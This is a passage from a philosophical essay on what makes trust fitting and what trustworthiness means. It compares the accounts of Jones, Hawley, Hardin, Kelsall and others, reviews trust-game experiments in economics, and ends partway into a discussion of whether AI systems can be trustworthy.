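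Shemmer's own principle is that the trustee should do what the trustor would have wanted, in pursuit of her original aim, if she had thought about the new circumstances. He qualifies this because people sometimes want foolish things. A drunk woman who gives a friend her car keys for safekeeping may want them back at the end of the party, when she is even drunker. But it would be just as bad to follow only the wishes of a wiser version of the trustor. Suppose Cyrano asks Edmond to take a flamboyant love letter to Roxane, and Edmond loses it. If Edmond delivers the message in dull prose because a better Cyrano would have been more modest, he lets the real Cyrano down. Shemmer concludes that the trustee should correct the trustor's wishes only in ways she would have wanted when she handed over the task.

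On this view there is a right answer about what a trustworthy person should do, but it may be very hard to find. Shemmer thinks the trustee's discretion comes from this difficulty. The view explains why trustors should forgive honest mistakes, and why friends, who know each other's wishes well, often make good trustees. It also fills a gap in Jones's account, since she says people often count on us to advance some vague project rather than perform a definite action.

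Shemmer also limits how much a trustee has to do. If Deedee agrees to drive three miles to deliver a parcel and then finds that the real address is 40 miles away, she may refuse without being untrustworthy, provided she would have refused a 40-mile trip at the start. Her refusal must make sense given her own concerns and must not come from prejudice against the person who asked her. She should then do whatever Limor would most have wanted among the things that are not too much to ask. If the babysitter would never have agreed to miss her meeting, she may catch the train, but she should choose between the neighbour and London based on what the parents would prefer.

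This limit seems too generous when the trustee's agreement has left the trustor with nobody else to turn to. Suppose the neighbour is out and the babysitter can't take the baby with her. If she had told the parents at the start that she would leave on time whatever happened, they could have asked someone else or stayed at home. Shemmer accepts that a trustee is under more pressure if she should have known that her refusal would have stopped the trustor from asking her, but he does not think she is required to act. Jones's account suggests that she should be. Jones observes that counting on someone often creates a dependence that did not exist before. The parents now depend on the babysitter because she said yes, and someone who treated their reliance as a compelling reason would stay with the baby and miss the train.

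## Experiments on whether being trusted changes behaviour

Pettit and Jones both think that people sometimes do something because someone is counting on them to do it. Everyday examples are weak evidence for this, since friends and neighbours usually have several reasons to help each other. Economists have looked for better evidence by studying strangers who deal with each other only once, for money.

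### The trust game

Most of these experiments use a version of a game that Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe introduced in 1995. The trustor has $10 and can send any part of it to an anonymous trustee. The experimenter triples whatever she sends, and the trustee decides how much to return. If she sends all $10, he receives $30. He might return $15, which leaves her $5 better off than if she had kept her money, or he might keep everything. A trustee who cared only about money would return nothing, and a trustor who expected this would send nothing.

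Cox and Deck (2006) report in *Assigning Intentions when Actions are Unobservable* that 28 of the 32 trustors sent more than the smallest positive amount, and 11 of those 28 got back more than they had sent. Hardin's account of trust as encapsulated interest does not easily explain these results, because the players had no future dealings to protect. He could reply that people bring habits from longer relationships into the laboratory.

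A trustee who returns $15 may be responding to the trustor's reliance on him. But he may also be generous and would have given $15 to any stranger, or he may dislike having more than other people, share windfalls out of habit, or see the $30 as a favour he wants to repay. He returns the same amount in each case, so we can't infer his motive from it.

Sending money in the trust game is also weak evidence that the trustor trusts the trustee. Nickel (2017), in *Being Pragmatic about Trust*, imagines that Francesca sends George $20 because she believes he regards her as an enemy and likes to keep his enemies close. Economists would count this as trust, but most philosophers wouldn't. The game is therefore better evidence of what motivates trustees than of whether trustors trust them in the philosophers' sense.

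### Trust that nobody chose

One way to isolate the effect of being trusted is to give trustees the same choice whether or not the trustor decided to trust them. *Positive reciprocity and intentions in trust games* (McCabe, Rigdon and Smith, 2003) compared a game in which the trustor chose whether to trust with one in which she had to. If trustees cared only about how much money each player ended up with, they would behave the same way in both games, but they cooperated less often when the trustor had no choice. According to Cox and Deck, only about a third cooperated in that game.

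Cox and Deck found essentially the same pattern in their own game. The trustor could end the game with $10 for each player, or let the trustee decide. The trustee could then take $25 and leave the trustor $15, or take $40 and leave nothing. Of the 33 trustees whose trustors let them decide, 21 (64%) left the $15. When other participants faced the same decision without anyone having trusted them, only 8 of 24 (33%) left the $15. These participants never saw the option of $10 each, so to check whether that mattered, Cox and Deck ran another version that included the option but used a coin flip in place of the trustor's choice. Almost the same proportion, 7 of 20 (35%), left the $15.

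About a third of people seem willing to share with a stranger who has not trusted them, and nearly another third share only with a stranger who has. Generosity, dislike of inequality and a habit of sharing can explain why the first third share, but not why more people share when they have been trusted.

Cox and Deck also tested how trustees behave when they can't be sure they have been trusted. The computer reversed a quarter of the trustors' choices at random, so a trustee might have a decision to make only because the computer had overruled a trustor who wanted to keep her $10. Only 20 of 59 trustors (34%) chose to trust. Genuine trust therefore accounted for 0.34 × 0.75, or about 25%, of all pairs, and reversed distrust for 0.66 × 0.25, or about 17%. A trustee with a decision to make was facing genuine trust about 60% of the time, though he had no way of knowing this figure.

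Even so, 11 of the 20 trustees (55%) cooperated. Cox and Deck conclude that trustees gave trustors the benefit of the doubt. But the numbers are small, and the difference from the groups that nobody had trusted falls just short of the usual standard of significance (p = 0.057, one-tailed). The trustors seem not to have expected this benefit of the doubt, since half of them had chosen to trust in the ordinary game. Pettit's theory requires trustors to anticipate that their trust will have an effect, and these trustors may have underestimated it.

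These results support the claim that Pettit and Jones share, but gratitude could also explain them. A trustor who lets the trustee decide gives up a guaranteed $10 and raises the trustee's payment from $10 to at least $25. The trustee may leave her $15 to repay the favour, without caring that she was counting on him.

### Repaying a favour and honouring trust

The economist Vittorio Pelligra designed a game to separate trust responsiveness from reciprocity. In *Trust Responsiveness* (2006), he argues that people in the economist Matthew Rabin's model of reciprocity repay material benefits, whereas a trust-responsive person responds to someone who has shown that she expects something of him and has exposed herself to harm. In Pelligra's "Gratuitous Trust Game", the trustee gets 10 if the trustor does not trust him, and also gets 10 if she trusts him and he honours her trust. If she trusts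 him expecting him to honour her trust, she has done him no favour, so he has nothing to repay. Pelligra predicts that a trust-responsive person will honour her trust anyway.

Pelligra starts with Pettit's idea that people want others to think well of them, and adds a distinction from Adam Smith. People want to deserve praise as well as to receive it, and they judge whether they deserve it by imagining how an impartial spectator would see them. Pelligra can therefore explain why trustees do what anonymous strangers trust them to do, even when those strangers will never find out who they are. His account is closer to Jones's than Pettit's is, since his trustee can have a motive when there is no reputation to win. But that motive is still a concern with whether he deserves praise, whereas Jones's trustee may think only about the person who is counting on him.

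Economists often explain trustworthiness by guilt aversion, the tendency to feel worse about an action the more one believes it will let someone down. Pelligra instead thinks that an expectation moves people only if it expresses a good opinion of them. Suppose a man slips away from work early, leaving one of his tasks unfinished, because he expects a colleague to finish it. A guilt-averse colleague would have some reason to do so, to avoid disappointing him. Pelligra thinks the man's trust is presumptuous and doesn't express a good opinion of his colleague, so she would not be showing trustworthiness by doing his work.

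Pelligra's article is theoretical. For evidence, he cites his own earlier work and experiments by other economists, one of which used his gratuitous game.

### Acting on what the trustor expects

Bacharach, Guerra and Zizzo (2007), in *The Self-Fulfilling Property of Trust*, ran 160 plays of three trust games in Oxford with 80 people, half trustors and half trustees. In all three games, each player gained £3 if the trustor trusted and the trustee honoured her trust. If he broke it, he gained £4.50 and she lost £3. The games differed only in what the players received if she did not trust him. In the "kind" game neither received anything, so trusting him gave him a chance to gain. In the gratuitous game he would have had £3 anyway. In the "needy" game she would have lost £1.50, so she had more need to trust him.

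Before choosing, each trustor stated how likely she thought her trustee was to honour her trust. Each trustee then saw the average of the other three trustors' statements and guessed what his own trustor had said. The experimenters did not show him her statement because a trustor who knew that he would see it might have exaggerated her confidence to influence him. Both players received money for accurate answers. The two then chose at the same time.

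On average, the trustees who honoured trust had made higher guesses of their trustors' confidence in them than those who did not. The table gives the proportion of trustees who honoured trust in each game, and the proportions that Bacharach and colleagues' statistical model predicts for trustees who thought their trustor had no confidence in them and for those who thought their trustor had complete confidence.

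| Game | Payoffs without trust (trustor, trustee) | Honoured trust | Predicted if he guesses 0% | Predicted if he guesses 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gratuitous | £0, £3 | 27% | 21% | 21% |
| Kind | £0, £0 | 40% | 21% | 70% |
| Needy | –£1.50, £0 | 52% | 21% | 92% |

In the kind and needy games, trustees were much more likely to honour trust if they thought the trustor expected them to. This is hard to explain as reciprocity. A trustor who is sure of getting her money back with a profit is not being especially kind, so trustees who repay kindness should do less for confident trustors. Engler, Kerschbamer and Page (2018) note in *Guilt averse or reciprocal?* that models of reciprocity predict a negative correlation between what trustees return and what they think trustors expect, while models of guilt aversion predict a positive one.

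But simple guilt aversion doesn't fit the table perfectly either. Suppose a trustee thinks his trustor's confidence that he will honour her trust is *q*, on a scale from 0 to 1. If she trusts him, she expects to gain 3*q* − 3(1 − *q*) = 6*q* − 3 pounds on average. If he breaks her trust, she loses £3, which is 6*q* pounds worse than she expected. Let *g* be the guilt he feels, measured in pounds, for each pound of her disappointment. Breaking her trust is then worth 4.5 − 6*gq* pounds to him and honouring it is worth 3, so he should honour it whenever *gq* is at least 0.25. If *g* is 0.5, for instance, he should honour it when he thinks she is at least 50% confident. This calculation uses only what happens after she trusts him, which is the same in all three games. It therefore predicts that trustees with the same guess about their trustor's confidence will behave the same way in each game,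 but their behaviour differed between games.

Bacharach and colleagues suggest that people mind disappointing those they feel sympathy or respect for, so *g* is higher when the trustor has been kind or was in need. They distinguish two motives: a trustee might not want the trustor to lose money she expected to have, or he might not want to lose her good opinion of him. The desire for esteem that Pettit describes would make him care about her opinion. The experiment can't separate these motives, because both grow stronger as her confidence rises.

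The gratuitous game seems to count against Pelligra, since trustees there apparently paid no attention to what trustors expected, but the evidence for this is less secure than the rest. In a fuller version of the statistical model, which included variables such as the trustees' age and sex, trustees' guesses about what trustors expected had a significant effect in the gratuitous game as well (p = 0.038). Bacharach and colleagues dropped that effect when they simplified the model.

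People may also behave better because an experimenter has just asked them what others expect of them. Guerra and Zizzo (2002), in *Trust Responsiveness and Beliefs*, checked this by comparing games in which they asked about beliefs and passed on a summary, asked but passed on nothing, or didn't ask at all. As far as they could tell, trust responsiveness did not depend on the questions.

### Do people expect others to think as they do?

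A more serious challenge is that trustees' beliefs about what others expect may not cause their generous behaviour, even though the two are correlated. Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues (2007) pointed out that the correlation might come from a "false consensus effect", the tendency to believe that other people think as we do. A trustee may first decide whether to return the money, and then assume that others expect him to do what he has decided.

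Bacharach and colleagues considered this possibility. They argued that if trustees had merely assumed that trustors expected them to do what they were already inclined to do, the relationship between guesses and behaviour would have been the same in every game, and it wasn't. This is a reasonable reply, but it assumes that people project their own inclinations onto others equally in each game. It would be more convincing to tell trustees what their trustors really expected and see whether they acted on it.

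In *Testing guilt aversion* (2010), Ellingsen and colleagues report three experiments in which the person deciding learned what their partner expected. In one, participants decided how much money to give someone. The other two were trust games, including one in which the trustee's action was hidden. The experimenters designed their questions to get honest answers from the partners about their expectations. The correlation between expectations and generosity was close to zero in all three experiments.

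Much of the correlation in earlier experiments probably came from false consensus, and most people probably care less about exactly how much others expect than those experiments suggested. Guilt-averse people who gave more to confident partners could instead have cancelled out reciprocal people who gave them less, but this is less likely because the two groups would have had to balance in three different games.

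This result counts against guilt aversion and part of Pettit's theory. If a trustee wants to keep the trustor's good opinion, one would expect him to try harder when her opinion is higher. The result matters less for Jones's account, because people can count on someone without being confident in him. If the new resident thinks it only 60% likely that her neighbour will remember to let the plumber in, she may still have built her week around it, and he has the same reason to be at home as if she had been certain. The comparison between chosen and unchosen trust is closer to what Jones has in mind. False consensus also can't explain its result, because the comparison doesn't rely on what trustees say about their beliefs.

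Later experiments have not settled how common guilt aversion is. In an experiment published in 2025, economists used a questionnaire to find out what trustees cared about, and showed both players the answers in some of the games. Guilt aversion was the most common psychological motive, though far from universal, and behaviour moved in the direction it predicts. Another experiment doubled the trustor's payoffs, so that guilt and dislike of inequality should change trustees' behaviour in opposite directions. Trustees behaved more like people who wanted equal shares.

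### When nobody can see who was trustworthy

Secrecy removes the motive that Pettit described in 1995 but not the reason that Jones describes, as in the case of the dead woman's letters. Experimenters can create similar secrecy through double-blind payment, in which even they don't know who made which decision. In an earlier experiment, Cox and Deck found that trustees cooperated significantly less under double-blind payment than when they collected their money in person, although trustors trusted just as often. According to EconPort, a teaching website about experimental economics, Cox and Deck also compared trustees with people whom nobody had trusted, and concluded that positive reciprocity did not explain the trustees' behaviour. They attributed the difference between this result and earlier ones to double-blind payment rather than to the size of the stakes.

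This is some of the best evidence that esteem matters. The trustor was counting on the trustee just as much under either procedure, so if her reliance were his only motive, the secrecy should have made no difference. But the esteem at stake was the experimenter's rather than the trustor's, since a trustor in an anonymous game does not know who the trustee is. Pettit can accept this, because on his theory witnesses strengthen the esteem motive. Jones could reply that a stranger behind two layers of anonymity hardly seems like someone counting on you, and that most people are only "almost trustworthy".

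A better test of Jones's claim would use double-blind payment in the gratuitous game and compare how trustees treat trustors who chose to trust with how they treat trustors whose decision was made by a coin flip. If trustees still did more for those who had chosen, neither gratitude nor a wish to impress anyone would easily explain it. But they might be acting on the desire to deserve praise that Pelligra describes, which doesn't depend on being observed. Payoffs and choices alone could not show whether a trustee was thinking about the trustor's reliance or about the kind of person he wanted to be.

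### Giving less under control

Pettit also thinks that close supervision can weaken the motive to be trustworthy. An experiment by Iris Bohnet, Bruno Frey and Steffen Huck (2001), which Cox and Deck describe, fits this prediction well. The trustor could enter a contract with the trustee, and if the trustee broke it, there was some chance that a court would enforce it and penalise him. When this chance was small, 75% of trustees kept the contract, compared with only 30% when it was intermediate and 86% when it was large.

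Cox and Deck explain the middle figure much as Pettit would. When the chance of enforcement is high, even a selfish trustee does better by keeping the contract. When it is low, a trustor who signs is taking a real risk on him, and he can see that she trusts him. In between, the courts protect her well enough that she would sign whatever she thought of him, so signing doesn't show trust, but enforcement is still too unlikely to make a selfish trustee keep the contract. About as many trustees cooperated as in the games where nobody had trusted them. However, the participants played repeatedly, so some may have been protecting future profits.

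Control can also come from the trustor herself. In 2006 Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld reported an experiment in which trustees gave less when the other player imposed a minimum on them. Some later experimenters have replicated the result and others have failed to. On Pettit's view, a trustor who sets a minimum shows that she doesn't expect the trustee to give that much freely, so he has less of her good opinion to lose. But he might also infer from the minimum what she would settle for, and give just that amount without feeling insulted.

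People can become less cooperative when threatened with sanctions, and Houser, Xiao and colleagues (2005) note in *When Punishment Fails* that researchers have attributed this to both intentions and incentives. A trustee may resent the person who made the threat, or he may treat the penalty as a price and decide that it is worth paying. Only resentment would support the idea that he had been responding to that person's trust.

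Bacharach and colleagues think that financial incentives can backfire by revealing that the trustor has little confidence in the trustee. In their model for the kind game, if an incentive led a trustee to lower his guess about the trustor's confidence from 60% to 30%, the chance that he would honour her trust would fall from about 50% to about 34%. The incentive would have to make up that difference before it had any net benefit. This rough estimate assumes that the trustee's guess affects what he does, which Ellingsen and colleagues' results call into question.

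Giving people more to lose by betrayal does not always make them less trustworthy. Bohnet and Baytelman (2007) compared an anonymous game played once with versions that let the players communicate, punish each other afterwards or play several rounds. They found that people were more willing both to trust and to be trustworthy when the rules gave them more to lose by betrayal. Trustees in these versions may have acted as they did because they feared punishment or wanted to keep a profitable partner, and Jones would not count either motive as responding to someone's trust.

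## Where the two senses give different verdicts

Some people in Cox and Deck's experiment shared money with a stranger who had not trusted them. A trustor paired with one of these people would have done well to trust him, though her trust might not have changed what he did. He might then be trustworthy in the fittingness sense but not the responsiveness sense. Other people respond eagerly when someone counts on them but still let that person down. The table gives a case for each combination.

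| | Moved by being counted on | Not moved by being counted on |
|---|---|---|
| Trust is fitting | A neighbour looks after a key because its owner is counting on him | A driver takes a girl home from a party because he never breaks a promise, and doesn't care that her father is counting on him |
| Trust is not fitting | A man rushes round whenever his sister's boiler breaks down, and makes it worse | A thief with glowing references accepts a key and empties the house |

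Most theories agree about the thief and the man with the boiler, but whether it is fitting to trust the driver depends on which theory of trustworthiness is right.

### Keeping a promise for any reason

The driver comes from an example of Katherine Hawley's, in which a girl's friend promises to take her home from a party and her father relies on the promise. Hawley counts this as trust, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, although the friend has promised the father nothing and may not know that he is relying on it. She thinks that trusting someone means believing that he has a commitment to do something and that he will do it. The trustor needn't believe that the commitment is his reason for doing it. For trustworthiness, Hawley writes, "it is enough to behave in accordance with one's commitment, regardless of motive". She counts many unspoken commitments, such as those that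 come with a job, and thinks people can have commitments they don't want.

As Hawley tells it, the example doesn't show that trust can be fitting without responsiveness. The friend may well care that the girl is counting on him, and he would probably care about her father too if he knew. Jones's definition depends only on what he would do if someone counted on him, so he could be trustworthy by that definition as well as by Hawley's.

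But suppose the driver keeps his promises only because he is proud of never having broken one. If another girl were stranded at the party and counting on him, and he had promised her nothing, he would drive off without her. He is trustworthy about the promised lift on Hawley's account but not on Jones's, because nobody's reliance moves him. Hawley seems to be right here, since the father could know about the driver's pride and still sensibly trust him. If the driver broke his promise because he had a better offer, the father would have a complaint that he couldn't have against a late bus.

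Festenstein (2020), in *Political Trust, Commitment and Responsiveness*, uses similar cases against any theory that requires trustees to be motivated by the trustor's interests. He counts both Hardin's and Jones's theories among these. A tennis player can trust her opponent to keep to the rules even if she suspects the opponent wants to humiliate her. Jones could reply that such an opponent may still treat the other player's reliance on a fair game as a reason to play fairly. That is true of some opponents, but not of one who plays by the rules only because winning by cheating wouldn't be humiliating enough.

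Hawley's formula seems too generous to people who keep their commitments by luck. A driver who promised a girl a lift might forget his promise and offer her one only because he likes her company. According to *‘Trusting-to’ and ‘Trusting-as’* (Kelsall 2022), Hawley deals with this in her later work by requiring trustworthy people to intend to keep their commitments, be able to keep them, and avoid taking on commitments that they won't be able to keep.

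### The men on the raft

Kirton, in *Matters of Trust as Matters of Attachment Security*, objects that people sometimes trust others to do things they have no commitment to do. His main example comes from Judith Herman's book *Trauma and Recovery*, in which a navy veteran told his therapist about the sinking of his ship. A destroyer arrived after about twelve hours and rescued the officers first, although they were in lifeboats and relatively safe. The veteran and the eight or nine others on his raft waited in the water for another six or seven hours, and some of the men drowned. Kirton says the veteran understood that taking officers first was normal military procedure, but he still felt betrayed. Herman thinks his own side's disregard for his life was more traumatic than the enemy attack.

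Kirton also mentions couples who agree that neither has to be faithful. One partner may still feel betrayed on learning that the other has been seeing someone else.

Hawley died in 2021, as *Trusting What Ought to Happen* notes, but she wanted a theory of trust to settle when trust is objectively appropriate, so she would probably have answered that the veteran felt betrayed without having been betrayed. His trust was real but not fitting, because the rescuers' commitment was to save the officers first. Kirton anticipates this answer and replies that it explains when trustees are to blame, whereas he wants to know what makes trustors liable to feel betrayed at all. In his view, people need secure attachments to individuals and groups, and they feel betrayed when someone's behaviour shows them that they don't matter.

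The answer works fairly well as a defence of Hawley's account of trustworthiness, since whether someone is trustworthy depends on whether trust in him is fitting, not on who would feel hurt. It works less well for her account of trust, because on her view the veteran trusted the rescuers only if he believed they had a commitment to save him, and Kirton insists that he had no illusions about what they had undertaken to do.

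Hawley could instead say that the navy had an implicit commitment to its enlisted men, which the rescuers broke. Kirton calls this ad hoc, because it infers a commitment from the mere fact that someone trusted. The objection is fair in the couple's case, since they made their agreement precisely to rule out such a commitment. It is less fair in the veteran's case, because a navy that sends men into battle arguably owes them an equal chance of rescue, and one can argue for this without appealing to how any of them felt.

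Jones can criticize the rescuers without showing that they had made a commitment. They could see that the men on the raft were counting on them, but they left the men in the water for hours while they dealt with people in less danger. Unless their orders excused them, Jones can say that they gave the men's reliance too little weight. Her account therefore explains the veteran's complaint better than Hawley's does, though Hawley's better explains the case of the proud driver.

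### Willing but incompetent

The man who tries to mend his sister's boiler treats her reliance on him as an excellent reason to come at once, but he doesn't understand boilers. Jones would not count him as trustworthy, because she requires competence as well as responsiveness.

His sister might nevertheless say, "He's completely trustworthy, but I wouldn't trust him with the boiler." She may see no conflict between these verdicts simply because she trusts him with her money and her secrets but not with her boiler. Her remark looks like the evidence for two meanings that we were looking for at the start, but this explanation is simpler. If someone asked her whether he was trustworthy with boilers, she would hardly say yes just because he is so willing.

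She is also unlikely to feel betrayed when the kitchen floods, unless he had assured her that he knew what he was doing. So "not trustworthy" covers people who deserve very different reactions. On Hawley's account, you distrust someone when you believe he is committed to doing something but don't rely on him to do it. Distrust is fitting towards the thief, who accepted the key, but not towards a woman who has never agreed to cook her partner's dinner. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jason D'Cruz thinks this definition is too broad. A financier who buys insurance against unpaid loans believes that the borrowers are committed to repaying and doesn't rely on them to do it, but he doesn't seem to distrust them. Hawley's definition may need revising, but she is surely right that people can fail to be trustworthy about something without being untrustworthy.

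### Trust that comes before trustworthiness

Therapeutic trust seems to change a person's place in the table, as when the parents in McGeer's example leave teenagers in charge of the house in the hope of improving them. Such trust may be unfitting when the parents give it and become fitting because they gave it, but this depends on how quickly the trust improves the teenagers.

Suppose a sixteen-year-old is planning a party for the weekend her parents are away. On Friday evening they give her the keys and tell her they are counting on her, and she is so struck by this that she cancels the party. On Jones's definition, she may have been trustworthy even while she was planning the party, because she would have responded if someone had counted on her, though neither she nor her parents knew it.

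Now suppose she holds the party anyway, feels ashamed, does better the next time, and after a year is thoroughly reliable. Her parents' trust on the first weekend was unfitting, and her later improvement doesn't change that. Their trust a year later is fitting, partly because they trusted her on the first weekend. If instead she has a change of heart on Saturday morning, trust that was unfitting on Friday night can become fitting while her parents are still away, just as a belief that it is raining can become true when the rain starts.

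Hardin thinks it is a mistake to trust someone for the sake of such improvements, but his account still allows some therapeutic trust. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he says that a rational trustor estimates whether someone "will be trustworthy under certain conditions" and revises the estimate as evidence comes in. Being left in charge of the house could be one of those conditions. If the girl's parents have seen her behave better when given responsibility, and know that she wants to keep their confidence, Hardin can treat their trust as an ordinary belief supported by good evidence. He objects only to parents who trust her against their own estimate.

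Hardin would say that parents like that only act as if they trusted their daughter. Jones can allow that their trust on the first weekend is unfitting but justified, even if the carpets are ruined. McGeer would call their attitude an especially substantial form of trust, because it goes beyond the evidence and rests on hope. A girl who learned that her parents had put her chances at one in three might not feel very trusted, though she might still want to prove them wrong.

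### Good reasons to distrust the trustworthy

The woman whose neighbour was a reformed burglar had good reason not to trust him, though trusting him would have been fitting. Whole groups of people can be in her position. For example, a hospital might have neglected patients from one minority for decades and since reformed. Its staff are now competent and treat every patient's reliance on them as a compelling reason to look after that patient properly. A woman whose mother suffered there during those decades knows nothing about the reforms, so she has good reason not to trust the hospital.

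In *Trust and distrust in institutions and governance*, Alfano and Huijts make this point about companies and public bodies. They argue that groups that have suffered oppression or discrimination can be quite reasonable in distrusting institutions that have let them down before. One of their examples is the Standing Rock Sioux's opposition to the Dakota Access Pipeline. Alfano and Huijts want trust to match what the evidence warrants, rather than to be as high as possible.

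Marginalised people are also often distrusted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Naomi Scheman among the philosophers who discuss how stereotypes present whole groups as untrustworthy. She recommends "corrective trust", which involves being sceptical of one's own distrust when it matches an oppressive stereotype, and trying to correct it. This is good advice for a landlord who feels uneasy about a tenant only because of the tenant's background, but it would be poor advice for the woman whose mother the hospital neglected. Her distrust is based on something the hospital did, so the hospital is responsible for putting things right.

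An institution can't earn trust by announcing that it has changed. Alfano and Huijts describe research on plans to store carbon dioxide underground, in which people trusted an organisation less if its arguments didn't match the motives they expected it to have, as when a company gave environmental arguments. They suggest that institutions should give everyone affected a real say in decisions, answer the questions people are actually asking, and appoint a wider range of people to senior posts. In one set of experiments, people trusted decision-makers more if industry and environmental groups both had a say, but not if only one group did, even if it was the one they trusted. Sham consultation can do harm. Some residents near a new power line in the Netherlands concluded that officials had listened to them only to avoid unrest.

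A hospital that followed this advice and gave former patients a say in its decisions would not only send signals but also learn what they were counting on it for. Without knowing that, it could not respond to them properly, however willing its staff were. Its reforms may therefore have been less complete than they seemed. Jones defines trustworthiness relative to the trustor, and Alfano and Huijts add that people can be more trustworthy towards some partners than others. The hospital may be trustworthy for most of its patients and less so for this woman, in which case her distrust is at least partly accurate as well as reasonable.

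### One role with several candidates

These cases help us decide whether "trustworthy" has two meanings, or one meaning and several theories. Alfano and Huijts take the second view without arguing for it. They first say that someone is trustworthy in a domain to the extent that she has a disposition that warrants trust, which leaves open what the disposition is, and then adopt Jones's account of it. On this reading, responsiveness is one theory of what that disposition is, alongside Hawley's commitments and Hardin's encapsulated interest. People who hold different theories can still mean the same thing by "trustworthy", just as two doctors can mean the same thing by "cause" when one blames a rash on washing powder and the other blames it on strawberries.

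This explains why philosophers treat each other's examples as objections. If Hawley and Jones meant different things by "trustworthy", Jones could ignore the proud driver, and Hawley could ignore the men on the raft. It also explains why competence turns up in all these theories, since it isn't fitting to trust an incompetent person with a boiler, whatever his motives. But it doesn't explain why every candidate does well with some cases and badly with others. Jones has trouble with the driver, Hawley with the raft, and Hardin with strangers who leave a sleeping passenger's bag alone. Philosophers have already spent decades looking for a better candidate and dismissing the awkward cases as mere reliance.

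### Different relationships and different needs

Kelsall explains this pattern by arguing that when one person trusts another to do something, she always trusts him *as* something, such as a friend, a doctor or a stranger. The task determines what skills he needs, and the relationship determines what motives he needs, if any.

For example, John tells Charlie a secret because he thinks they are close friends. Charlie actually dislikes him, and keeps the secret only because John is rich and well connected. John would be hurt to discover this, although his secret is safe. Kelsall explains that John trusted Charlie as a friend, and a friend should keep a secret out of good will. In another case, a beggar trusts a devout Christian to keep her vow to help him. He expects her to act from religious duty, and it doesn't matter if she feels no good will towards him. Baier's theory explains John's case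 but not the beggar's. Hardin's explains the beggar's case but implies that Charlie is trustworthy. Kelsall thinks that Baier and Hardin both mistake what trustworthiness requires in certain relationships for what it requires in general.

The same could be true of Jones's theory. Kelsall says a trustworthy friend needs no motive beyond the fact that someone is counting on him. But the girl's father trusted the driver only as someone who had given his word, and the driver's pride was enough for that. If the driver had been his brother, the father might have hoped for more.

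Kelsall's view also explains why someone might say, "You can trust Charlie with a secret, but he isn't trustworthy." The speaker has moved from Charlie's record of keeping secrets to his failings as a friend, much as the sister moved from her brother's honesty to his plumbing. Both remarks make sense without giving "trustworthy" two meanings.

Some relationships seem to call for motives that have little to do with trust. Kelsall compares Renfield, Count Dracula's servant, with Van Helsing, a loyal friend of Dracula's enemies. Renfield obeys out of fear and a desire for immortality, and Kelsall stipulates that nothing could defeat these motives, whereas Van Helsing might desert his friends in extreme circumstances. Kelsall accepts that Renfield is more trustworthy as a minion than Van Helsing is as a friend, though he thinks trust between friends is a finer kind of trust. If being a trustworthy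 minion just means being reliably afraid, it is hard to see how trusting a minion differs from relying on security guards to frighten off poisoners. Kelsall can reply that Renfield has promised Dracula his loyalty and would betray him by breaking that promise. But then it is the promise that makes this a case of trust, and Kelsall's view looks like Hawley's with an extra condition that varies from one relationship to another.

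Pluralists go further and deny that trust is a single thing. Clark (2024), in *The Foundations of Corporate Trustworthiness*, defends what he calls a radically pluralist view. Like Jones, he starts from people's limits and their dependence on each other, which make them vulnerable in many ways. He argues that "trustworthiness" refers to the features of people that reduce these vulnerabilities without anyone having to control them. Because the vulnerabilities differ, so do the features. For any kind of dealing, Clark suggests asking which feature reduces the main vulnerability most robustly, meaning for the widest range of people and matters and over the longest time. He thinks we are vulnerable to businesses mainly because we rely on them, so a trustworthy business would recognise and act on the obligations it takes on when it invites people to rely on it. This is a kind of responsiveness,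 but Clark counts it as only one of several forms of trustworthiness. A small child, for example, needs affection from its parents as well as reliable meals, so a different feature might matter more in a parent.

Pluralism explains why it is so easy to find counterexamples to theories of trustworthiness. When a philosopher has one kind of vulnerability in mind, a case involving another kind can usually provide a counterexample. Pluralism is less good at explaining why people disagree. Suppose John's sister says that Charlie isn't trustworthy, and John replies that Charlie has kept his secret. A pluralist can say that both are right, because they are thinking of different ways in which Charlie could hurt John. But they may still be arguing about whether John should keep confiding in Charlie, and in that case they can't both be right.

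Clark's pluralism is also compatible with "trustworthy" having one meaning. Reducing other people's vulnerability without needing to be controlled is a single role, and different features fill it in different dealings. Similarly, one patient's rash may come from strawberries and another's from washing powder, but "the cause of the rash" means the same in both cases. The view that different features fill one role seems to fit the examples best. When a person's only reason to help is that someone is counting on him, as with the dying woman's letters, trust in him is fitting only if he responds to that reason. But when he has made a promise, it may be enough that he can be relied on to keep it.

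The flatmate who has no interest in the student's diary may be the nearest thing to evidence that "trustworthy" has two meanings when the domain and the relationship are held fixed. Suppose he would shrug if he learned she was counting on him. Two of their friends might agree about all this, yet one might call him trustworthy with the diary while the other refused to. They could still argue about whether the student is entitled to expect more from a flatmate than the safety of her diary.

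## Whether it can be fitting to trust a machine

A locked drawer would keep the student's diary as safe as her uninterested flatmate does, but most philosophers would say she was relying on the drawer without trusting it. Yet people now speak of trusting machines that look for tumours, drive cars and assess loans. In 2019 an expert group set up by the European Commission published *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. Ryan's *In AI We Trust* (2020) notes that the group knew people don't usually call machines trustworthy. The group still wanted to apply the word to artificial intelligence (AI) itself, as well as to the people and organisations behind it.

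*Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI* (Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues, 2023) lists the seven requirements that the guidelines set. People must be able to oversee the system and keep control of their own decisions. The system must be safe and technically robust, protect privacy and handle data properly, be transparent, treat people fairly, and be good for society and the environment. Somebody must also be accountable for it. Suppose a hospital buys a system for detecting cancer that meets all seven. Robustness makes it more likely to diagnose a patient correctly. Transparency gives her doctors better evidence of how accurate it is, but doesn't make it more accurate. Accountability mainly concerns what the people who built and run the system will do if it fails. A small environmental impact is a good reason for the hospital to choose one system over another, but doesn't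 affect whether the patient's diagnosis is right. So some of the requirements are properties that could make it fitting to trust the system, while others provide evidence about it or reasons to use it.

Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, object more generally that such lists don't explain why any particular property belongs on them, and that a system with every listed property might still be merely reliable.

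### Ryan's case against trusting AI

Ryan thinks that no list could make these systems trustworthy, because trust requires things that machines don't have. He finds that three kinds of theory of trust share some conditions. The trustor is confident that the trustee will do something, thinks the trustee competent to do it, and is vulnerable if the trustee fails. AI can meet these conditions. A passenger may get into a self-driving car confident that it will take her home, the car may drive well, and she may be badly hurt if it doesn't.

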